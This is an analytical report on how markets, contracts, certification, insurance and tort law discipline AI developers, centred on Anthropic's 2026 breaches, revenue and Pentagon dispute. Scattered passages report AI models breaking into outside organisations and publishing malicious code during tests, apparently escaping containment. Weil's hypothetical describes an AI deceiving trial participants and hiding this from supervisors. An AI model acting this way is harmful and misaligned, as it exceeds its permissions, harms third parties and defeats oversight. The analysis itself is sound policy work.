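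Customers' spending commitments that Anthropic had not yet booked as revenue also rose, from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September, according to Kahn. Anthropic was offering cheaper tokens to customers that accepted multi-year deals with a minimum spend, so discounts may explain much of the increase. Still, a customer that had lost trust in the company over the break-ins would have been unlikely to sign such a deal.

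Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. The figure could be that high even if many customers had left. Suppose a group of customers spent $100 a year ago and spends $900 now. They may all have stayed, or customers responsible for $10 of the original spending may have left while the rest spent ten times as much.

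Gross retention, which fell by about a point at CrowdStrike, would distinguish between these two cases. Net retention is also a poor guide to July because it compares customers' spending with a year earlier, and Anthropic had grown enormously before anyone knew about the breaches.

OpenAI's business revenue is harder to judge. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, noted in August that the company was not listed and didn't disclose its finances. Its total annualised revenue reportedly rose 35% during part of the third quarter, which makes a large overall loss of customers unlikely, though some cautious businesses may have left.

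### Why did Anthropic's growth slow?

Anthropic's growth rate fell partly because the company had become so large. To grow by 144% again, it would have needed $28 billion of revenue in the third quarter, about $11 billion more than it got.

Lower prices also contributed to the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. That difference is a small part of the slowdown and may be an overestimate, since lower prices probably led customers to buy more.

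Business spending in Ramp's data stalled just after the breaches, but price cuts may explain the stall. Growth fell from 42% in July to 1.5% over August and September, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report. Businesses kept using more tokens over that period, and both developers had cut some prices roughly in half.

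The same thing happened in October. Kharazian reports that spending rose 1.65% while the average token price fell 21%. If both figures cover the same purchases, businesses bought about 29% more tokens than in September. Customers who had become afraid of the models would have used them less.

Rival models probably mattered more than the breaches. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that people disliked three of Anthropic's Opus models in a row and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Astra came out in September, too late to explain most of the quarter, but OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 in July. According to Kitson, Kharazian linked OpenAI's recovery to its new products' appeal to software developers.

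Both commentators also mention Anthropic's data retention rule, which was already in force when the quarter began. Anthropic's breaches became public only on 30 July, and the company relaxed the rule on 1 September. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) covers both the replacement safeguards and the company's response to the breaches. If Anthropic's share recovered in October because customers felt reassured, it's hard to tell which announcement reassured them.

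Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, which is plausible because many people take holidays in July and August. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue a year earlier was only $1.4 billion and growing extremely fast, so its own history is no use for estimating a seasonal dip.

Mowshowitz doesn't list the breaches among his explanations, but they could have had a moderate effect that went unnoticed. If they cost Anthropic 2% of its revenue in August and September, the loss was about $230 million, and revenue would otherwise have grown by 49% instead of 47%. Nobody can isolate an effect of that size while prices, models and retention rules are all changing at once.

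New models and lower prices fit the evidence best because they explain why OpenAI gained while customers' total use kept rising. The retention rule probably did some harm among banks, law firms and other customers with confidential data. The breaches are the weakest explanation, mainly because OpenAI grew after the more serious of the two disclosures.

### The leak in South Korea

In November 2026, account information leaked from Claude Enterprise, the version of Anthropic's chatbot for large organisations, reportedly affecting about 100 South Korean companies. *앤트로픽 기업 계정 정보 유출 후폭풍⋯클로드 고객 기업들 '노심초사'* (최, 2026) describes how customers reacted in the first few days.

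The retailer CJ OnStyle, which had made Claude its official AI platform in June, said it had confirmed it was not affected. Samsung SDS provides Claude to 70,000 employees across Samsung companies, and LG CNS is extending it across the LG group. Both told 최 they couldn't confirm whether the leak included them. An employee of another technology company that uses Claude said the company needed to check its defences against suspicious emails and was waiting for the results of Anthropic's investigation.

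The article doesn't mention any customers leaving. One industry source called the leak embarrassing for a company that had marketed itself in South Korea as secure and reliable. Others expected businesses to review their accounts and which outside software could access them. Those reviews are a cheaper way for a customer to protect itself than replacing a system that tens of thousands of people use.

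This evidence does not rule out that the leak lost Anthropic business. The article appeared on 11 November, while South Korea's privacy regulator was still investigating and the names of the affected companies were not public. Ramp's index covers US businesses, and Anthropic's third-quarter accounts end in September, so neither can show what happened next. If Korean customers react like the clients of the Japanese auditor ChuoAoyama, many will wait for the regulator before deciding. Renewals of large contracts in 2027 will be better evidence of the leak's effect.

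### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The best-documented losses of business at an AI developer followed a government decision. When Anthropic wouldn't drop its limits on military use of Claude, the Trump administration cancelled its contracts and designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) explains that the label had historically applied to companies tied to foreign adversaries.

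Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters story, summarises what its executives told the court about customers, without naming them:

- A partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in a project for the US Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue.
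- A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million and gave the dispute as its reason.
- Another customer paused a $15 million contract.
- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. A pharmaceutical company wanted to shorten its contract by ten months, and a financial firm halted talks over $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Sees Clients Step Back Following Government Ban*. (Those talks may be part of the $180 million.)

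Anthropic had reason to stress the damage, because it was asking the court to stop the government. But the examples are specific, and the customers' motive is easy to understand. A company that sells to the Pentagon could lose that business by using Claude where the ban applied. Even companies without defence contracts couldn't be sure how widely the government would apply it. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", after accounting for how likely each customer was to assume the broadest reading of the ban.

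But more businesses signed up with Anthropic that month than in any month before. In March, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6%, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, which concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off". Publicity may have helped. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that consumers were moving to Claude in large numbers because of the same dispute, and some of them presumably run small companies.

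Both accounts can be true. The losses that Anthropic listed in court total about $300 million, which would be less than 3% of second-quarter revenue even if they had all come in a single quarter. Ramp's index can also gain small new customers while a few large ones cut their contracts. So the public figures did not show a reaction that certainly happened, and they could have missed a similar reaction to the July breaches.

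The court rulings make it hard to tell whether Rao's estimate was too high. On 27 March, a judge blocked the government from enforcing the ban while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its prospectus, Anthropic still warned that customers might delay purchases, refuse to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

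Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that when staying with a developer threatens their own income, business customers can act within days or weeks, without waiting for a contract to end or for engineers to finish testing another model. But in this case, customers protecting themselves penalised a developer for refusing to loosen its restrictions. A developer that feared losing these customers would have had a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

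### What investors could tell us

Researchers can't do an ordinary event study of the July breaches or the first news of the Korean leak, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public share price at the time.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are a possible substitute. Mowshowitz reports that they implied a fall of about 4% in Anthropic's value on the news of its slower third quarter. That news was not about a safety failure, but a researcher could look for a similar movement on 21 and 30 July. The result would be rough, because a few large bets can move a small market.

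Even a clear fall in a developer's market value wouldn't prove that customers were leaving. SpaceXAI's market value fell after the Democrats won the November midterm elections, because investors worried about Elon Musk's relationship with President Trump. Kharazian found no evidence that businesses would stop buying SpaceXAI's products and thought investors had overreacted.

### A test that could settle it

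A better test would track each customer's purchases before and after the breaches. For every business that was paying Anthropic in the spring, the researcher would record how many tokens it bought each month from Anthropic and from a supplier with no breach to disclose. Tokens are a better measure than dollars because prices were falling.

If a customer's use of Claude grew by 20% after July while its use of Google's models grew by 30%, the ten-point gap would be the first estimate of how much the breach slowed growth in the customer's use of Claude. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both suppliers equally, such as the holidays or a tighter AI budget.

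Better models at Google could still explain that gap, so the researcher would also compare different kinds of customer. The breaches should worry a company that lets AI agents work on its own servers more than one that uses the same model to draft letters. If the first kind cut back by ten points more than the second, a new Google model would be a less convincing explanation, unless it was especially good for agents. Separating customers with zero data retention from the rest would help remove the effect of Anthropic's June rule.

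Another comparison could use the nine days from 21 to 29 July, when customers knew about OpenAI's breach but not Anthropic's. Companies that paid both could have moved work to Anthropic almost at once, especially through a routing platform, and daily records of their use would show whether they did. Nine days is too short for a security review or a new contract, though, so this comparison would detect only the quickest reactions.

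It is difficult to choose a comparison supplier that the breaches didn't affect. If customers moved from Anthropic to Google, Google would grow faster, and the gap between their growth rates would count the same lost work twice. If the breaches made customers distrust all AI agents, Google would lose work too, and the gap would be too small. Using several comparison suppliers, including some that host open models, would help show how large these errors are.

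Ramp already has payment records for individual businesses, and cloud providers that sell several developers' models can see how many tokens each customer uses. About 30,000 businesses in a sample of 70,000 were paying Anthropic in July, which is enough to detect a small average effect. If a typical customer's use rises or falls by 50% from month to month for unrelated reasons, averaging over 30,000 customers reduces that noise to about 0.3%.

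The effect on revenue would be harder to measure because so much revenue comes from so few customers. The top 1% of a sample of 70,000 is only 700 businesses, which would leave noise of about 2% even if they all spent similar amounts and made their decisions independently. Many are technology and finance companies backed by venture capital, so they are likely to change suppliers at the same time. For the five customers that provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, it would be more useful to ask the people who negotiate their contracts what they did after July.

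## What can contracts, certification and insurance do in place of reputation?

A business that can't judge an AI developer's safety work can still protect itself by asking for compensation in the contract, relying on an auditor's certificate or buying insurance. These substitutes do less to protect people outside the deal. Developers' standard contracts leave most losses with the customer, the common certificates mainly cover data security and management procedures, and an insurer has reason to worry about an outsider's loss only if its client would have to pay for it.

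### What the standard contracts promise

Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, but smaller ones normally accept the developer's standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025 both usually limit what a customer can recover to what it paid in the previous 12 months. A later version of OpenAI's terms has the same limit, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

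| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments, except after gross negligence or deliberate misconduct |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions that include breaches of security or confidentiality |
| Outsiders' legal claims that the developer will pay | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Checks on the developer | No audit right in the main terms | A copy of its security audit reports, once a year |
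| Leaving early | At any time, by giving notice | Only in limited cases, such as a serious breach that OpenAI fails to correct |

OpenAI's exceptions are narrow. If OpenAI breaches its security duties, a customer can claim lost profits, but the total still can't exceed 12 months' payments unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. A customer that promised a minimum spend also owes the rest of it if the agreement ends early, unless the customer left because OpenAI breached the agreement.

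Both companies offer an indemnity, a promise to pay someone else's legal losses, if an outsider claims that the service infringes copyright or other intellectual property. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to these indemnities. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) lists "uncapped indemnities" among the prospectus's disclosures, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has accepted unlimited liability for faulty answers.

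Customers have few contractual ways to learn about a safety failure. The main clauses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts do not require the developers to report one, although Anthropic's customers must promptly tell Anthropic if someone hacks their account. OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic each attach a separate agreement on personal data, and European law requires companies that process personal data for others to report breaches and allow audits. A European customer could use those rights if its clients' records leaked, but they would not entitle it to be told that an AI agent had broken into a third party's computer.

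Some contract clauses may weaken reputational discipline. Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers may never hear about a complaint. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also bars each side from making public statements about their relationship without the other's written permission, so a customer that left over a safety failure would have to be careful about explaining why publicly.

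### A $2 million loss under a $50,000 limit

Suppose a retailer pays a developer $50,000 a year for an agent that manages its orders. The agent deletes the order database, and the retailer spends $200,000 on repairs and loses $1.8 million in profit while its website is down. Anthropic's standard terms would exclude the lost profit and limit recovery for the repairs to $50,000, so the retailer could recover at most 2.5% of its $2 million loss. It might recover nothing, because Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and makes the customer responsible for deciding when a person should check the output.

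The same limit makes contract damages a weak reason for the developer to take care. If it has 1,000 customers like this retailer, each with a 1% chance of such a loss every year, their expected losses total $20 million a year, while the developer's expected payments total no more than $500,000. A testing programme that halved the risk would save the customers $10 million but save the developer at most $250,000 in damages. If the programme cost $5 million, the developer would need some other reason to run it, such as fear of losing those customers.

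CrowdStrike's 2024 outage led to a dispute over a contractual limit on liability. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited any liability to single-digit millions. Delta sued and argued that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, which is a common way around such limits.

There is a reasonable case for limiting a developer's liability. The developer doesn't know whether a customer will use its model to write birthday greetings or run a warehouse, and only the customer can keep backups or make an employee approve deletions. A developer that covered every loss would have to charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones. But this argument is much weaker for failures that the customer can't prevent, such as a fault in the developer's security.

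Steep (2026), in *Unlimited Liability*, an essay on companies' use of AI, argues that buyers should involve their lawyers and risk managers early and negotiate contracts that divide the risk more sensibly. Useful changes would include a higher limit on the developer's liability for failures within its control, prompt notice of serious incidents and a right to end the contract without penalty after one. Notice might matter most, because customers can't punish a failure they never hear about. There's some evidence that demanding buyers get results. The Italian utility's contractors met far more of its requirements once it began to audit them and use the scores in awarding work, although the utility was checking work done for itself.

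### Strangers and the contract

Someone outside the contract who is harmed by an AI model gets nothing from the contract, but isn't bound by its 12-month limit either. She can sue the developer for her full loss if the law gives her a claim, though the contract may make someone else pay. OpenAI's customers promise to cover its costs from outsiders' claims related to the applications they build. If a patient sued OpenAI because an insurer's tool had wrongly refused her treatment, the software company that built the tool might have to pay. That gives the software company a reason to test its tool, but leaves OpenAI with less reason to improve the underlying model.

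These contracts protect copyright holders better than any other third party. Copyright holders can sue, they have won large sums, and developers have promised to cover their claims against customers. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, and Sellers reports that the company's insurance did not cover all of it. The prospect of such bills gives developers good reason to watch where their training data comes from. Developers have made customers no similar promise about claims from people defrauded by criminals with a model's help.

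No customer contract applied to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. According to *OpenAI escaped and hacked just days ago* (Sellers, 2026), one of Anthropic's models published malicious code in a public software library during a test, and the code ran on 15 real systems before it was removed. The owners of those systems had no contract with Anthropic.

### What the certificates examine

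Corporate security teams ask for a SOC 2 report more often than any other document. For this report, an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Anthropic gives customers access to its Type II reports through an online compliance centre.

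A SOC 2 examination is the right one for a bank that wants to know who could read its files. It covers who has access to the servers, how the supplier handles staff who leave, and whether the supplier detects intruders. It doesn't test what the model will do, so a developer could have an excellent SOC 2 report even if its model explains how to grow a dangerous virus.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard specifically for AI. To be certified, an organisation must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and their effects on people and society, and audit itself regularly. The assessment therefore has to consider people who aren't its customers. But the organisation largely decides which risks are acceptable, and the auditor checks that it has a sound process and follows it, without independently measuring how dangerous its models are. Anthropic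 announced its certification in January 2025, more than a year before its models broke into three organisations because a contractor had left test machines online. An auditor reviewing Anthropic's procedures could easily have missed a misunderstanding like that one.

AIUC-1, introduced in 2025 by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to testing behaviour. It applies to AI agents and covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society, including misuse for cyberattacks and weapons. Testers try to make the agent leak data, produce harmful content or take actions it shouldn't, and they repeat the tests during the year because models change.

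An AIUC-1 certificate applies to an agent that a company sells, which often runs on another developer's model. The certification isn't designed to examine how that developer trains and tests unreleased models. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and a customer could buy only certified agents without learning anything about that danger.

### Does certification make companies safer?

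Certification can indicate safer operations. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, studied American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workers' safety. These workplaces had fewer injuries and illnesses than others even before certification, and the number fell by about 20% afterwards. This is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, an AI standard that also covers how organizations manage risk. But catastrophic AI failures are too rare for managers to count and learn from as they do with workplace injuries.

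A lax certificate can be worse than none. Edelman (2011) found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's was easy to get. Sites with a stricter seal were slightly more trustworthy than average.

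Even an honest auditor can check the wrong thing. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. TÜV reviewed paperwork and made visits PIP knew about in advance, but it didn't test the implants.

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of changing this arrangement in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other engineers recheck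 some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report wrongly that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

AI customers could copy much of the Gujarat audit scheme. A group of banks could pay into a fund, let it choose the developers' auditors and commission surprise repeat tests. But the auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could close factories, and the owners probably cut pollution because they feared the regulator. An honest report that a model endangers third parties would have less effect if it went only to customers who weren't in danger themselves.

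Unlike reputation, an audit could reveal to customers that a safeguard is weak without revealing to criminals how to get past it. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) point out in *AI Governance through Markets* that an auditor can examine a developer's secrets without publishing them.

### How insurance could reward care

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay a $1 billion claim. The expected claim is $10 million a year, and an insurer that adds 20% for its costs and profit would charge $12 million. A new safeguard would halve the risk and cost $3 million a year. If the insurer can verify the safeguard, it can cut the premium to $6 million, and the developer saves $3 million a year overall by installing it. If the insurer can't verify it and charges $12 million either way, the developer loses $3 million a year by installing it. Insurance would then make the developer less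 careful than if it had to pay the claim itself.

The best evidence that insurance can protect third parties comes from petrol stations. US law requires the owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay to clean up leaks, which can contaminate the neighbours' water. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that costly leaks became more than 20% less frequent after a state closed its public clean-up fund and owners had to buy private insurance. Unlike the fund, private insurers charged more for riskier tanks.

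Cyber insurance has a less impressive record. Tomei and colleagues credit it with encouraging better security, since insurers can charge poorly protected companies more or refuse to cover them. But *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the market took about 20 years to mature and still didn't develop the means of verification that would have let insurers curb risk as well as price it.

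An insurer can look up a fuel tank's age and whether it has a double wall, but nobody has an equally simple measure of whether an AI model will misbehave. Past claims are also a poor guide when developers replace their models every few months. In this respect, insuring AI looks more like insuring against cyberattacks than insuring fuel tanks. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one pilots use to report near misses, which would give insurers data for calculating risk.

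Insurers could also do some of the checking themselves. American fire insurers paid for early work at Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since the 1890s. An insurer that must pay for fires has good reason to want honest tests. The company behind AIUC-1 similarly links its certificate to insurance, and the start-up Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor clients' AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It's too early to know whether either approach reduces accidents.

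### Insurers that exclude AI and insurers that cover it

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so a policy might cover an accident involving a chatbot because nothing in it ruled that out. Existing policies may still cover some losses. For example, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), cyber or property insurance may cover losses when a failed logistics platform disrupts a supply chain.

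In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from a company's general liability policy. The definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so it would apply to most coding agents.

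The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals against lawsuits. The exclusion applies to almost any use or development of AI, including a client's failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated. The newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence lists AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity among the insurers that have also filed AI exclusions with state regulators.

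An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it. Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the standard wording, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but said that broad exclusions could drive clients away and that some insurers might prefer to charge extra for the risk.

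Some insurers already sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. In November 2026 Cowbell launched one for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. The policy pays for the business's own losses and for claims by outsiders when, for example, an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data (Bacudo 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). In Britain, CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, after Beazley made a similar move (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

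These policies mostly put pressure on the business that uses the AI. If the retailer's insurer charges less for agents that need approval before deleting anything, the retailer will switch that setting on, which will prevent some accidents. The policies put pressure on the developer only if insurers also charge customers of safer models less. The developer would then have a reason to compete on safety, at least the kind that affects claims.

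An insurer that pays a claim can normally try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, including an AI developer, but it is bound by any liability limit in its client's contract with the developer. If Cowbell had paid the retailer's $2 million, it could have recovered at most $50,000 from the developer under the standard terms.

### A loss too large to insure

Anthropic warns investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophe involving AI (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The prospectus passage that Nolan quotes adds that the harm may be more than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole industry, could cover. A company has to list its risks in a prospectus and may be sued for leaving one out, so the wording tends to be pessimistic. But insurers had shown the same reluctance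 a year earlier. In October 2025, Semafor described a gap between what AI companies needed and what traditional insurers could provide.

AI failures are also hard to insure because they can hit many businesses at once. Insurers can cover thousands of houses because the houses don't all burn down in the same year. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will have to pay more than $20 million only about once in 600 years. If all 1,000 businesses rely on the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve, and a small insurer would go bankrupt.

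Insurers normally deal with this by capping payouts, which also limits how much care they can encourage. If the policy for the developer with the $1 billion risk paid out at most $100 million, the premium would be $1.2 million, and halving the risk would save $600,000 a year, too little to pay for a $3 million safeguard. The developer would still have reason to install it if it expected to pay the other $900 million itself, but much less if it couldn't afford to.

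Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could help. Investors in these bonds earn a high rate of interest, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose their money and it goes towards the losses. The bonds pass part of an insurer's risk to global capital markets, which have far more money than the insurance industry. But each bond needs a clear trigger, and they cite the CrowdStrike outage as a case where triggers didn't match the losses. Bonds also can't compensate people who have died in a pandemic. And a bond would make a developer more careful only if investors could recognise a careful developer and charge it less.

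### The proposal to govern AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues make the general case for using insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investors' checks to govern AI alongside regulation. These tools are partly self-enforcing, because a company that ignores them pays more for insurance or loses a sale. They can also adapt faster than legislation. All four depend on comparable information, so the paper's main recommendation is that developers disclose the same facts about their models in the same format.

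The paper values an AI investment with a simple formula:

value = *E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*)

*E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) is how much the return could vary, and *λ* is how strongly the company dislikes uncertainty. Better information about risk can lead a company to buy a safer product even if its expected return is slightly lower.

But *E*(*X*) is the company's own return, and Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it. Suppose a project has an expected return of 100, a variation of 40 and a *λ* of 0.5, which makes it worth 80 to the company. It also does 50 of expected harm to others, which a safeguard costing 5 would reduce to 10. Installing the safeguard would lower the project's value to the company to 75, so the company won't install it, however good its information is. If the company had to pay for the harm, the project would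 be worth 30 without the safeguard and 65 with it.

The paper's own examples fit this pattern. Commercial landlords improved their own roofs when insurers raised premiums. The video-call company Zoom hired outside security firms and strengthened its encryption after criticism in 2020, which protected its own users, though US regulators were also investigating it. BP is the example that involves harm to strangers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, it paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and settlements, and its market value fell by 55%. Tomei and colleagues credit pressure from investors with improving BP's safety and shifting money towards renewable energy. Investors had reason to press BP because the law had made it pay for the damage. But in 2025 BP cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year, partly under pressure from investors who wanted higher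 profits.

Purchasing standards also depend on what the buyer wants. Tomei and colleagues point to the US military, whose budget of $916 billion lets it impose strict requirements on suppliers. In 2026 the Pentagon used that power to demand that Anthropic place fewer restrictions on Claude.

Private contracts can protect strangers, but only when one of the parties would have to pay for harm to them. Property owners, for example, commonly require builders to carry insurance against injuring passers-by, because an injured passer-by might sue the owner too. A bank that buys AI services has no comparable reason to make the developer insure against helping a stranger build a weapon, because nobody would expect the bank to pay the victims.

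## What do liability law, regulators, investors and employees add?

Courts and regulators can make an AI developer pay for harm to third parties, while its customers mostly don't. But damages deter much less when a disaster would cost more than the developer is worth, and fines under American state laws are tiny. Investors and employees can also punish conduct that customers ignore. In late 2026 safety staff resigned and more than 1,000 people signed a statement against Anthropic, but outsiders have so far seen no measurable effect on its valuation or hiring.

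### Making developers pay for harm to strangers

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $2 million a year and save scam victims $10 million a year. The developer's customers lose nothing to the scams, so they give it no reason to install the safeguard. If victims could recover all their losses from the developer, installing it would leave the developer $8 million a year better off. The developer would still benefit if victims could recover 30% of their losses, but not if they could recover only 10%.

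Many victims would recover nothing. Someone who loses her savings to a scammer has to discover that he used AI, find out whose it was, and convince a court that the developer's carelessness contributed to her loss. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that this is especially difficult when the developer has published its model for anyone to run, because the developer then has no record of who used the model. Liability can therefore give a developer a reason to publish its model this way, even though that is the riskier kind of release.

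A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer took too little care, whereas under strict liability the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for the most advanced AI. In Noema, he compares developing such AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that negligence liability would only make developers adopt established precautions, and nobody has yet established how to make a very capable model safe. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would have a reason to look for new precautions. Ramakrishnan mostly prefers negligence, because developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. A model that finds security flaws may help thousands of organisations fix them and a few criminals exploit them. If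 its developer had to pay for every crime, it might never release the model. Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies instead of excusing the developer from paying for harm.

Negligence law may also be less lenient than Weil fears. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A jury would probably want to know why the company had released such a model.

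Product liability, which is stricter than negligence in some respects, covers only things that a company sells or distributes, so it probably wouldn't help the organisations whose systems OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered during tests. Those organisations could still sue for negligence.

### When a disaster would cost more than the developer owns

A judgment-proof developer can't pay all the damages it might owe, so liability doesn't fully deter it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three levels of safety. The last two columns follow from his figures, assuming strict liability.

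| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Cost to the developer, including expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents $1.8 billion more in expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so it does best with the basic programme.

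Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better in this situation, because a developer that takes more care has a better chance of escaping liability. By his own numbers, this could lead the developer to choose the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one. If the advanced programme were certain to satisfy a jury, it would cost the developer $50 million in all, compared with $60 million for the basic one. The comprehensive programme would still cost $200 million, far more than the developer could save.

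A developer facing ruin can also become more reckless. After one disaster, a company that expects to lose everything in court may rush out another risky product, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster towards superhuman AI.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they can still afford to. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. When it struggles to find volunteers, it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so ordinary compensation would be $10 million.

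But a system that deceives its supervisors could have caused much more harm. Suppose the jury decides that using it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would have the court award each participant an extra $20 million in punitive damages (damages beyond compensation), for a total of $2 billion.

US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss. In Weil's example, the punitive award is 200 times the loss. He argues that state courts or legislatures could change these rules, but *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that his scheme may violate the constitutional right to due process. The paper also questions whether such awards would show developers clearly what to fix. It argues instead for a government insurance scheme that charges each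 developer according to its risk.

The award depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put it at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil admits that this is a serious difficulty. He replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

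Weil's proposal also requires small failures to come before large ones. If systems this dangerous led to a successful lawsuit only one time in ten, a developer would expect to pay about $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. Weil concedes that liability works poorly when small failures rarely give warning of large ones.

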